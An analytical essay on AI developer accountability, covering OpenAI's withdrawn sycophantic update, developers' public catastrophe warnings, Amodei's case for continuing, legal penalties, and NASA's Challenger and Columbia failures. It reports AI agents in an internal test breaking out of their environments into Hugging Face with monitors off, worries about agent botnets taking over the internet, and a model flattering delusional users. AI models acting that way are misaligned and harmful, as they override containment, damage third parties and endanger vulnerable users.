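OpenAI published its post-mortem four days after it began withdrawing the update, when it needed to win back users' trust. Calling the launch "the wrong call" admits bad judgement but implies good faith. The plaintiffs' lawyers have the opposite interest, because a company that knew about the danger looks far worse to a jury than one that misread a test. They can choose the most damaging quotations, some of which come from unnamed people in press reports. The employees who spoke to the Times also had interests, since some talked with the company's approval and others had lost internal arguments.

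The Slack channel messages are probably the most useful evidence about the April update. OpenAI's description of vague unease would be misleading if testers wrote that HH might encourage a delusional or suicidal user and the people who approved it read those messages. If testers complained only that the model was too effusive, the post-mortem would be close to the truth. Georgetown Law also asks who authorized the release, what score an update had to reach, and which internal reports had already documented sycophancy. An investigator should also look for the record of the choice between GG and older versions, including any estimate of how many users GG might harm.

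For the 2024 launch, investigators would need the test schedule from before Altman heard about Google's date, the safety team's request for more time and his reply. A message showing that he moved the date would prove that competition mattered, which both explanations allow for. Evidence of calculation would have to be more specific, such as a reply in which he conceded that the tests were inadequate but argued that OpenAI could deal with any harm later. If he wrote that earlier models had caused no serious trouble and this one wouldn't either, that would fit normalization better.

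Sworn testimony could fill gaps in the documents, particularly testimony from former safety staff, who have less reason to protect the company. But the lawsuits may end without resolving the question. The parties could settle before a trial makes the records public. A jury could also find OpenAI strictly liable for a defective design without deciding what Altman or anyone else believed, because that claim concerns the product.

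## Developers who state the danger and proceed

Lawyers suing OpenAI hope to find private messages in which its leaders admitted a danger. Some AI leaders have already made the far graver admission in public that the technology they are building could be catastrophic, and they continue to build and release it. Neither explanation of the Challenger launch fits this behavior well. NASA's managers did not expect to lose a shuttle, and an amoral calculator who expected a disaster would usually keep quiet about it.

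### The warnings of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 38-page essay in January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized it as a warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly. In another essay, Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding regulation modelled on the American aviation regulator's.

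In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described an "open secret" among developers. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) wrote that they had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent it. She was writing with hindsight and about developers in general, so her remark doesn't show that anyone expected trouble from that particular evaluation. But it weakens the excuse that nobody could have foreseen such an incident, and if OpenAI's executives shared the expectation, leaving the monitors off is harder to defend.

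Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

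Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "[W]e really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

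Days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not propose stopping. He called building AI too fast "reckless", but thought that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

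These warnings are mostly about future systems. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger also said current risks were low. Someone can therefore believe everything Hubinger wrote and still think a model like Fable 5 is safe enough to release. The gamble is in continuing to build more capable models, which the income from each release helps to pay for.

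### The case for going on

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a fuller justification. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not a careful one takes part.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome better.
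3. A developer can stay at the frontier only by releasing models.

If all three are true, a careful developer may do more good by continuing than by withdrawing, even if it thinks a catastrophe is possible.

### Whether others would build it anyway

The argument that powerful AI will be built anyway leaves out when it would be built. If rivals would need three more years to reach the same point without Anthropic, its participation gives the world three fewer years to prepare. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

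Rivals' plans also depend on one another. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. OpenAI's representatives told reporters they had discussed a pause with companies including Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). If each company would slow down once it trusted the others to do the same, the premise that rivals will continue anyway holds only as long as the companies fail to agree. Coxon thinks the Hugging Face attack made such a deal between American developers more viable, although he doubts that the world is on track to avoid a global race. The premise is stronger for China, because one American company's decision to stop would not bind anyone there.

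It would count heavily against the premise if a verified agreement held for a year or two, or if a leading developer held back a kind of model and its rivals then failed to supply it. Researchers could test the second case with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, by measuring how long customers had to wait for a comparable model from another company. A wait of weeks would support the premise, while a wait of a year would suggest that restraint by one company gains useful time.

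### Whether a careful developer helps

Amodei's main evidence is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which responsible practices spread through competition for staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

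This may well happen, but expressing interest commits a developer to little, and the person reporting that interest runs the company that benefits from the story. A better test would be to record when each developer adopted a burdensome practice and what else was pushing it to do so. Anthropic's current commitment allows such a test. In September it promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, and by November it had begun working with them. If its main rivals do the same without a legal requirement, that would support Amodei's case, but a White House accord has since advocated similar steps, so it will be hard to tell how much credit Anthropic deserves. The idea also did not have to come from a frontier developer, since Toner had pointed in July to the regulators who work inside large banks as a possible model for overseeing AI.

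A careful developer also has to do more good by example than it does harm by speeding everyone up. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe would be 12% without a careful developer, and that its example makes the other companies safer and cuts the risk by a fifth, to 9.6%. If the faster race then raises that risk by a tenth, the total is about 10.6% and the developer has helped. If the race raises it by half, the total is 14.4% and everyone would have been safer without the developer. The two effects cancel if the increase is a quarter. In general, if the example removes a share s of the risk, the developer does net harm once the race raises the remaining risk by more than s/(1 − s).

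The more valuable Amodei thinks extra time is, the more harm he must admit that acceleration does. His partial answer is that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. On this view, bringing the whole process forward by a year lost little useful time, provided that the race did not also shorten the period in which models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Since he believes progress sped up drastically in the summer of 2026, the race may now be shortening that period.

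Careless rivals can also influence the careful company. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. In November, Amodei wrote that if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This commitment is much weaker, because a company can fail to control its present models while still believing that somebody will eventually learn how. He names no result that would change his mind. If Anthropic keeps loosening its commitments towards those of its rivals, and the rivals copy only what requires little sacrifice, the premise is probably false.

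Any developer can also make this argument about itself. If four companies each proceed because they believe they are the most careful, at least three of them are wrong.

### Whether staying at the frontier requires releases

Training leading models is expensive, and investors want to see products. *AISN #86* reports that Anthropic's sale of shares on 19 November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A company that had never released anything would have struggled to raise that much.

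This shows that a frontier developer needs some products, but it doesn't justify any particular release. A need for income isn't enough to justify launching in June with a known flaw rather than in September without it. The developer would have to show that waiting three months would make it lose its place among frontier developers.

Anthropic's history suggests that it can withstand delays. Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and Karpf describes it as winning the race. If both are right, Anthropic has held back without losing its position. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. The premise that a developer cannot delay without falling behind would look stronger if one held back a finished model for several months and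 then lost the staff or investors it needed to keep training new ones. The premise would be hard to maintain if several developers held models back that long and kept their places.

Even if all three premises hold, the argument sets no upper limit on the danger. It would justify a developer creating a 29% risk of catastrophe if a rival would otherwise create a 30% risk. It also leaves the decision to the developer, although everyone else would share the consequences. This was one of Coxon's reasons for leaving. He called entering the final stage of the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and thought it would require extraordinary confidence that no better course was available.

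### A comparison with principled disagreement

Principled disagreement comes closest to this pattern among the three theories that Kagan and Scholz collected. In that theory, a company defies only the rules it finds unreasonable. Amodei accepts much of what his critics want, including audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He openly gives moral reasons for this view.

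However, no law requires Anthropic to stop, and he is asking for stricter laws than the ones it already obeys. The analogy would fit better if Anthropic defied a government's order to pause, and nothing he has written suggests that it would.

Amodei and Hubinger already agree with their critics about much of the hazard, but they dispute whether one company's withdrawal would reduce it. A regulator might persuade a company that objects to a safety rule by showing that the hazard is real. For Amodei and Hubinger, more evidence of danger might instead strengthen the case for continuing, because a more dangerous technology seems to have a greater need for a careful builder. Only evidence about their premises, such as whether withdrawal would reduce the hazard, could change their decision.

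Self-interest can still shape people's principles, as Kagan and Scholz recognized. Someone who has spent years building a valuable AI company has a motive to believe that the world needs it.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Sceptics think the warnings serve the companies' commercial interests. In the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, experts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, just before elections and planned share sales. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

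Quartz had already read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". His September proposal gives that reading some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would suit a company that is ahead. Campaigning for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals would be more convincing evidence of sincerity.

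The writer Scott Alexander (2026) considers the commercial explanations clearly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now warn the public. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander counts Hinton as unaffiliated, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

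Alexander also shows that Amodei held these fears before he had a company. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a recorded discussion of the risks from superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Alexander also argues that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have certainly hurt AI developers in some ways. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own admissions when he announced a bill to pause AI development, and nonprofit groups have quoted such statements in a lawsuit.

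This is strong evidence that Amodei and others sincerely fear the technology, but weaker evidence that the fear explains what they do. In 2017 Amodei's answer to the arms race was cooperation between developers, and he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. The idea that his own company should lead the race carefully came later and, by his account, was part of the reasoning that led to Anthropic. He could be sincere about the danger and still have accepted the premises of that idea too easily because they allowed him to keep building.

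Coxon's testimony is useful because he gave up his job, and likely millions of dollars in shares, to give it. He denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and reported that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. If so, the companies are not exaggerating for effect. But playing down a danger in public is also a sign of calculation, so their private messages would be worth reading. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalized the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them but believed that no one else would act responsibly.

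An amoral calculator could also believe that others will build the technology anyway. Suppose one company's withdrawal would lower the chance of extinction only from 10% to 9.9%. By staying, its executives accept an extra one-in-1,000 chance of dying in return for a fortune, and some people would take that bet for themselves. Staying also adds about eight million expected deaths among the world's eight billion people, which an amoral calculator would ignore. The belief that others will build it anyway is convenient for both kinds of decision-maker, so an executive who repeats it reveals little about which kind he or she is.

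The justification could also have become a normalized belief that people at a company share and no longer examine. Unlike NASA's engineers, staff at an AI developer would have got used to working on something they call deadly. Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between calculated and felt risk would explain how a person could sincerely state a 10% chance of extinction and still prepare a release. The weakened promise to stop also looks like the shift in limits that normalization produces.

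Amodei, however, changed his position after the Hugging Face incident and told other companies to act as if it had happened to them. People who had normalized the danger would more likely have treated the incident as another company's mistake. Staff at Anthropic also argue about the justification in public, and Coxon resigned over it. A developer could check for drift by asking employees each year what finding would make them want to stop, and comparing the answers. If the findings they named two years earlier had since occurred and they now named worse ones, the change would be hard to explain except as normalization.

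On this evidence, Anthropic is best described as making a sincere moral calculation that may be mistaken. Unlike amoral calculators, its leaders count the harm to other people, and they expect that it could happen, which NASA's managers did not. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap because everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop it alone. That may be too generous, because a trapped person has no choice, while the premises about timing and releases leave a developer with several options.

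The calculation also rests on numbers that nobody can check. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people hear Hubinger's 10% as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. His objection is fair, but even a more accurate figure would not settle whether Anthropic should continue. That depends on the difference between the risk if it stays and the risk if it leaves, which the 10% does not estimate. A developer that relies on this argument could publish estimates of both risks, with its reasons, and revise them before each major release.

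## What penalties can change

A government can raise the cost of a dangerous release without determining whether the executives are sincere. Under the decision rule, an amoral calculator releases the model if the gain, G, exceeds p × F, where p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. Different penalties change different terms in this comparison.

Fines and civil liability both raise the penalty for releasing a flawed model (F). Liability raises it roughly in proportion to the harm, because a company that loses in court has to pay for the damage it did. Liability can also raise the chance of being penalized (p), since injured people can sue even if the regulator is short of staff. Inspections and whistleblower protection raise that chance too. An order that stops a release, or makes the company hand over its profits, reduces the gain from releasing the model (G).

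p may be low to begin with. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds by large public companies are ever discovered. At that rate, a fine has to be more than three times the gain to deter a calculating company, even if every discovered fraud is fined.

Personal sanctions affect a separate calculation, in which managers compare their own gain with their own penalty. Suppose an executive owns 1% of a company that would earn an extra 200 million dollars by releasing an AI model early. Her share is 2 million, so an expected personal fine of 3 million should stop her. But if the board doubles her stake, her share rises to 4 million, which exceeds the fine, and she releases the model. Admati and colleagues show with a mathematical model that companies can offset penalties on managers by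 raising their rewards like this, paying their fines, or insuring them. A prison sentence is harder to offset, which may be why the jailing of four Ohio businessmen frightened the electrical price-fixers so much.

Leniency can also encourage violations. If a company would gain 200 million from breaking a rule but faces a 50% chance of a 600 million fine, its expected penalty is 300 million, so it obeys. But if the authorities offer a 75% discount on fines to companies that report themselves, it can break the rule, confess, pay 150 million and keep 50 million. Admati and colleagues assume that misconduct remains profitable after penalties, so they show what a calculating company could do, not how often companies do it.

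### Inspections, fines and injuries

Some of the best evidence on real penalties comes from American factories. In *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, Gray and Scholz compared injury records at 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 with inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. When an inspection led to a penalty, injuries at the plant fell by 22% over the next few years. Inspections without a penalty appeared to have no effect. They estimated that OSHA's enforcement reduced injuries by about 2% across the whole sample.

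The size of the penalty made little difference. John Scholz, who had earlier helped to describe the amoral calculator, began this research believing that simple deterrence models explained most of how companies respond to regulators. By 1997, he thought they explained only a small part (Scholz, 1997, *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*). He suggests instead that busy managers overlook hazards until a citation draws their attention to them, and then fix them because accidents are expensive rather than because of the fine. *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, an analysis of the same plants, also favours this explanation. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) add that an inspection may also remind a company of its legal and moral duties.

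Inspectors impose penalties where they find hazards, so the penalized plants probably had more to fix than the others, which could account for part of the difference between inspections with penalties and those without. Still, if small fines produced most of the improvement, the hazards probably came more from inattention than from calculation.

The most recent review of workplace inspections is more favourable to large fines. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). The two newest studies alone showed an 11% reduction. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, and almost all the research was observational.

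Schubert and colleagues also report that penalties make enforcement more effective only when they are high. They warn against generalizing from this, because regulators may reserve orders and fines for companies that ignored earlier letters. The finding need not contradict Scholz, who was writing about the ordinary range of administrative fines. Differences within that range may matter little even if a much larger fine would change a company's behaviour.

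One study in the review suggests that companies caught committing violations in one American state sometimes commit fewer there afterward but more in other states. An AI developer fined in Europe might likewise delay its next model there but release it on time everywhere else.

### Corporate crime more generally

Evidence on corporate crime as a whole is weaker. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources for research on offences such as price-fixing, pollution and fraud. The table gives some of their average correlations from studies that looked at one point in time. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a positive one means that stronger enforcement went with less offending.

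| Type of enforcement | Whose offending | Estimates | Average correlation (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.083 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.061 (−0.18 to 0.06) |
| Several types together | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 (0.00 to 0.19) |
| Several types together | Companies | 6 | 0.114 (0.01 to 0.22) |

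These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.083, differences in punishment account for less than 1% of the differences in offending. The result for regulatory policy is also inconsistent with eight other studies, which compared groups of companies and found a large benefit, averaging 0.87 standard deviations.

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues concluded in *What Works?* (2016), from 80 estimates in 58 studies, that a mixture of measures works most consistently. Simpson and van Rooij still cited that analysis in 2026 as the work on deterring corporate crime. But the 2014 averages for companies, 0.114 for a mixture and 0.083 for punishment alone, are close and their confidence intervals largely overlap, so they don't show that adding other measures makes punishment work better. Such studies may also underestimate the effect of punishment, because regulators tend to punish the companies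 that offend most.

Simpson and colleagues counted what people said they would do as well as what they did. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave MBA students short scenarios about price-fixing, bribery, falsified sales figures and illegal emissions. They varied the details and asked how likely the students would be to do what the manager did. The threat of punishment influenced students with weak moral objections but hardly affected those who thought the act seriously wrong. The scenarios made the offence plain, so the study can't show how penalties affect someone who sees nothing wrong.

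Larger fines have not clearly reduced corporate misconduct. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses data gathered by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin on nearly 275 companies prosecuted between 2001 and 2018. Repeat offenders tended to be larger companies whose fines were small relative to their size, as the decision rule would predict. Fines grew over time, but complaints and reports of suspected financial misconduct did not fall. Those are imperfect measures of crime, because people may complain more as they learn where to complain.

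Some managers never hear about the penalties that are supposed to deter them. The same essay describes a survey in which researchers asked managers about an environmental case from their own state and industry. Only about 40% had heard of it, and those who knew most about enforcement were no more likely to report improving their own compliance. AI developers are few and follow each other closely, so they would almost certainly hear about a fine on one of them, but they might still decide that it had nothing to do with them.

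### People who expect no harm

Vaughan argues that punishment cannot deter people who regard what they are doing as normal, because they expect to gain from it and lose nothing. If a manager puts the chance of disaster at one in 100,000, NASA's official figure for the shuttle, and stands to gain $200 million by going ahead, even a penalty certain to follow a disaster would have to exceed $20 trillion to change the decision.

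She adds that fines can increase the pressure that helped make the danger seem normal. A company that has just paid a fine has less money to meet the same targets. Watson (2025), which linked surprise OSHA inspections to census records for individual plants, provides some indirect support. High fines reduced employment and made closure more likely, while low fines had the opposite effect. If the remaining workers had to produce as much as before, they would have been under more pressure, but the plants may have produced less.

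Regulators face a difficult choice because a fine large enough to deter a company that weighs penalties against profits would also strain one that has gradually come to accept known flaws. The leading AI developers may be shorter of time than of money, so suspending a release for three months could put more pressure on staff to rush the next one than a fine would.

Vaughan's argument is strongest for penalties that depend on harm. A manager who is sure that a model is safe still knows whether the company ran a required test or reported an incident, and can expect a fine if it didn't. OSHA inspectors could likewise impose fines for a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone. If Scholz is right about attention, those fines influenced managers who had stopped noticing a danger, whom Vaughan thinks penalties can't deter.

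An OSHA inspector can see that a machine's guard is missing. But an inspector who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures for the space shuttle's boosters would have found most of the paperwork in order. Similarly, a fine for skipping a safety evaluation would not apply to a developer that ran every evaluation but had come to accept bad results.

### Boards and insurers

Liability could also give people outside the team a reason to look for dangers that the team no longer notices. Scholz describes insurers as a second source of safety standards and monitoring. He writes that insurers, consultants and regulators draw on overlapping but different experience, so each may discover different patterns of harm. How much this helps depends on how independently they look. If staff, directors and an insurer each had an even chance of missing a hazard, and each examined the evidence separately,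 all three would miss it one time in eight. If the directors and the insurer read only the staff's summary, they would miss it whenever the staff did.

Liability can change who sits on a company's board even when the personal cost to directors is small. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued the company's directors in Delaware, and in 2021 a judge allowed the case to proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with relevant safety experience. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, so the directors themselves paid little, as Admati and colleagues would expect.

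Delaware law holds directors liable if they fail in bad faith to oversee a company, but not if they sincerely trust a reassuring report. NASA's headquarters was told about the O-ring erosion and advised to keep flying. Directors in the same position would probably not be liable, so they would have little legal reason to question the advice.

Insurers have little history of AI losses from which to set a price. An insurer that can't estimate a risk may exclude it from the policy instead of sending someone to investigate. Scholz thinks harms from new products are the least understood part of the subject, because companies usually discover an invention's commercial potential long before its dangers. Research on those dangers also helps competitors who did not pay for it, so each company has a reason to do too little of it.

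Scholz argues that if liability were raised for every company until the most error-prone ones became careful, better-managed ones would spend too much on safety. He suggests aiming inspections at the error-prone companies instead. An AI regulator would first have to work out which developers are error-prone, and the developers' own reports may not reveal it.

### Penalties for AI developers

The main legal threats to AI developers differ in what triggers them and in how much they can cost.

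| Law | What can trigger a penalty | Possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrictions on market access |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, failing to report a serious incident, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
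| US Federal Trade Commission Act | An unfair or deceptive practice | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Tort law | Harm to particular people | Damages, sometimes including an extra sum as punishment |

The European fine is the only one of the three regulatory penalties that grows automatically with company size. The European Commission has been able to impose it since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A one-in-five chance of the maximum fine would outweigh a $200 million gain only if the developer's annual turnover were more than about $33 billion. The maximum fine under SB 53 would remove only 0.5% of the same gain, even if the developer were certain to pay it. A calculating company would ignore that fine unless there were hundreds of violations or the bad publicity cost it much more.

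SB 53 may be more useful for the records it creates than for its penalties. A large developer that significantly changes its safety framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An investigator could then compare that justification with what executives said in private.

Regulators can apply several of these rules without proving that anyone made a deliberate calculation. The Commission can fine a negligent provider, and a statement can deceive customers even if the company believes it. In negligence cases, including some of the suits over GPT-4o, a sincere belief that the model was safe is not a complete defence if a reasonable developer would have known better. But developers who hold that belief may not expect a penalty, in which case the prospect of one would not have deterred them.

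American consumer-protection law is strongest against concealment. A developer that fully describes a flaw in its system card has a good defense against a charge of deception, whether or not it should have released the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could challenge the release as unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh. Fines can become large once a company is under an FTC order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of a 2012 order.

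The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The documents and testimony could reveal what executives believed, even if the inquiry never leads to a penalty.

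The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg. The investigations would concern AI agents that left their test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that some lawyers think the law exempts such tests as research. That argument may help OpenAI, since the Hugging Face break-in came from an internal test.

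Both companies had disclosed the incidents that the Commission wants to investigate. If disclosure leads to a heavy fine, a calculating developer has a reason to say less about the next incident. If disclosure greatly reduces the fine, the developer may take less care to prevent one. A regulator could reduce both problems by penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident, while still setting the fine for the incident higher than the cost of preventing it.

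### Harms too large for damages

Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value at its share sale, released a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss would be at most $1.5 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for them. Admati and colleagues list limited liability and bankruptcy among the reasons that penalties fail to deter, and no court could award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

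In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting some of the cost of a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose a careless way of running AI agents leads to 20 small break-ins and a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion, so dividing it among the 20 break-ins would add $500 million to the damages for each one.

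This would make near misses expensive, which might counteract people's tendency to find them reassuring. It could also influence a company that has come to regard break-ins as routine, because the company would pay repeatedly and before any disaster. But no court can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the sums would give developers a strong reason to hide small failures.

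Another approach is to ask a court to stop the activity. On 12 November 2026, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Such an order would remove the gain from continuing development, so its effect would not depend on what executives believe or how much their companies could pay.

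The suit is only weeks old and faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry because of a harm that has not yet happened. If executives' public warnings help the nonprofits win, other executives will have a reason not to warn the public.

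## What changes to the organization can achieve

A fine or a court order puts outside pressure on a company but leaves its staff to decide what to change. Vaughan wants regulators to change the conditions in which people judge danger, which she admits would mean intruding by law on matters that organizations usually keep private. She spends only a few pages of her 1998 article on these proposals and asks for more debate, but she ties them to the causes she had found at NASA.

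She proposes that regulators counter competitive pressure by making top executives match goals to resources. If a company lays off staff without lowering its targets, the remaining staff have to produce more, and violations become more likely. She would hold executives accountable for what subordinates do under that pressure, even without a "smoking gun".

Vaughan borrows ideas for countering structural secrecy from the law professor Christopher Stone, whose *Where the Law Ends* (1975) argued that regulators should focus less on what a company decides than on how it decides. A legal settlement could force a company to set up detailed internal reporting, let in government inspectors, protect whistleblowers and give board seats to directors who represent the public. Allan McDonald's case shows why whistleblowers need protection. Thiokol demoted him after he testified about the night before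 the Challenger launch, and it reversed the decision only under pressure from Congress.

Vaughan proposes frequent on-site inspection by a regulator as a remedy for a belief that everyone in an organization shares. The inspectors negotiate improvements and seldom punish, and they may notice what the staff take for granted. She concedes that frequent visits could teach some employees to hide things better. Inspectors can also pick up the staff's assumptions. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident government inspectors in the years before 2002, when workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid.

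### NASA after Challenger

After the Challenger accident, the shuttle did not fly for 32 months. Engineers redesigned the booster joint with a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that kept the joint from opening under pressure. NASA created a safety office at headquarters, moved control of the programme from Texas to Washington, and in 1987 opened a confidential channel for reporting hazards. The government took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which removed much of the pressure to earn launch fees. Together, these changes affected every cause in Vaughan's account.

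The shuttle then made 87 flights without losing a crew, and the redesigned joint never caused a disaster. If the risk had stayed at one loss in 25 flights, the rate up to and including Challenger, the chance of 87 flights without a loss would have been about 3%. So either the changes made the shuttle safer or NASA had been unlucky in 1986.

The next shuttle accident, the loss of Columbia, was caused by insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank. The original design rules prohibited anything from coming off the tank and hitting the shuttle, because its heat shield could withstand very little impact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found evidence of lost foam on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had usable pictures. Staff came to treat the damaged tiles as something to repair between flights. On at least six flights before Columbia's last,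 large pieces had broken off one spot near the struts that held the shuttle's nose to the tank. One of those pieces dented a booster in October 2002. NASA asked for an analysis of the cause but allowed the deadline to be pushed back until after Columbia was due to land.

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and a piece of foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but the board counted three requests for pictures and none succeeded. The engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer model tested only on debris hundreds of times smaller. According to the board, they also had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986, and they couldn't do so without pictures. Managers concluded that the foam was no threat to the crew. On 1 February hot gas entered the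 damaged wing, and the shuttle broke up over Texas.

NASA's confidential reporting channel was of little use here. Engineers could use it to raise concerns that nobody had heard, but their managers had already heard this one and weren't persuaded.

### Wrong, weak or worn away

There is evidence that different reforms failed to save Columbia for different reasons. The new joint could only prevent failures of the joint itself. The safety office was too weak. The Rogers commission had asked for one with direct authority over safety work across the agency, but the board found that the office lacked that authority and that safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Other changes did not last. In 1996 NASA moved control of the shuttle back to Texas, and over the decade before the accident the programme lost roughly 40% of its purchasing power. Meanwhile,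 managers had set a firm date in February 2004 for a milestone in building the International Space Station, and some received a screensaver that counted down to it.

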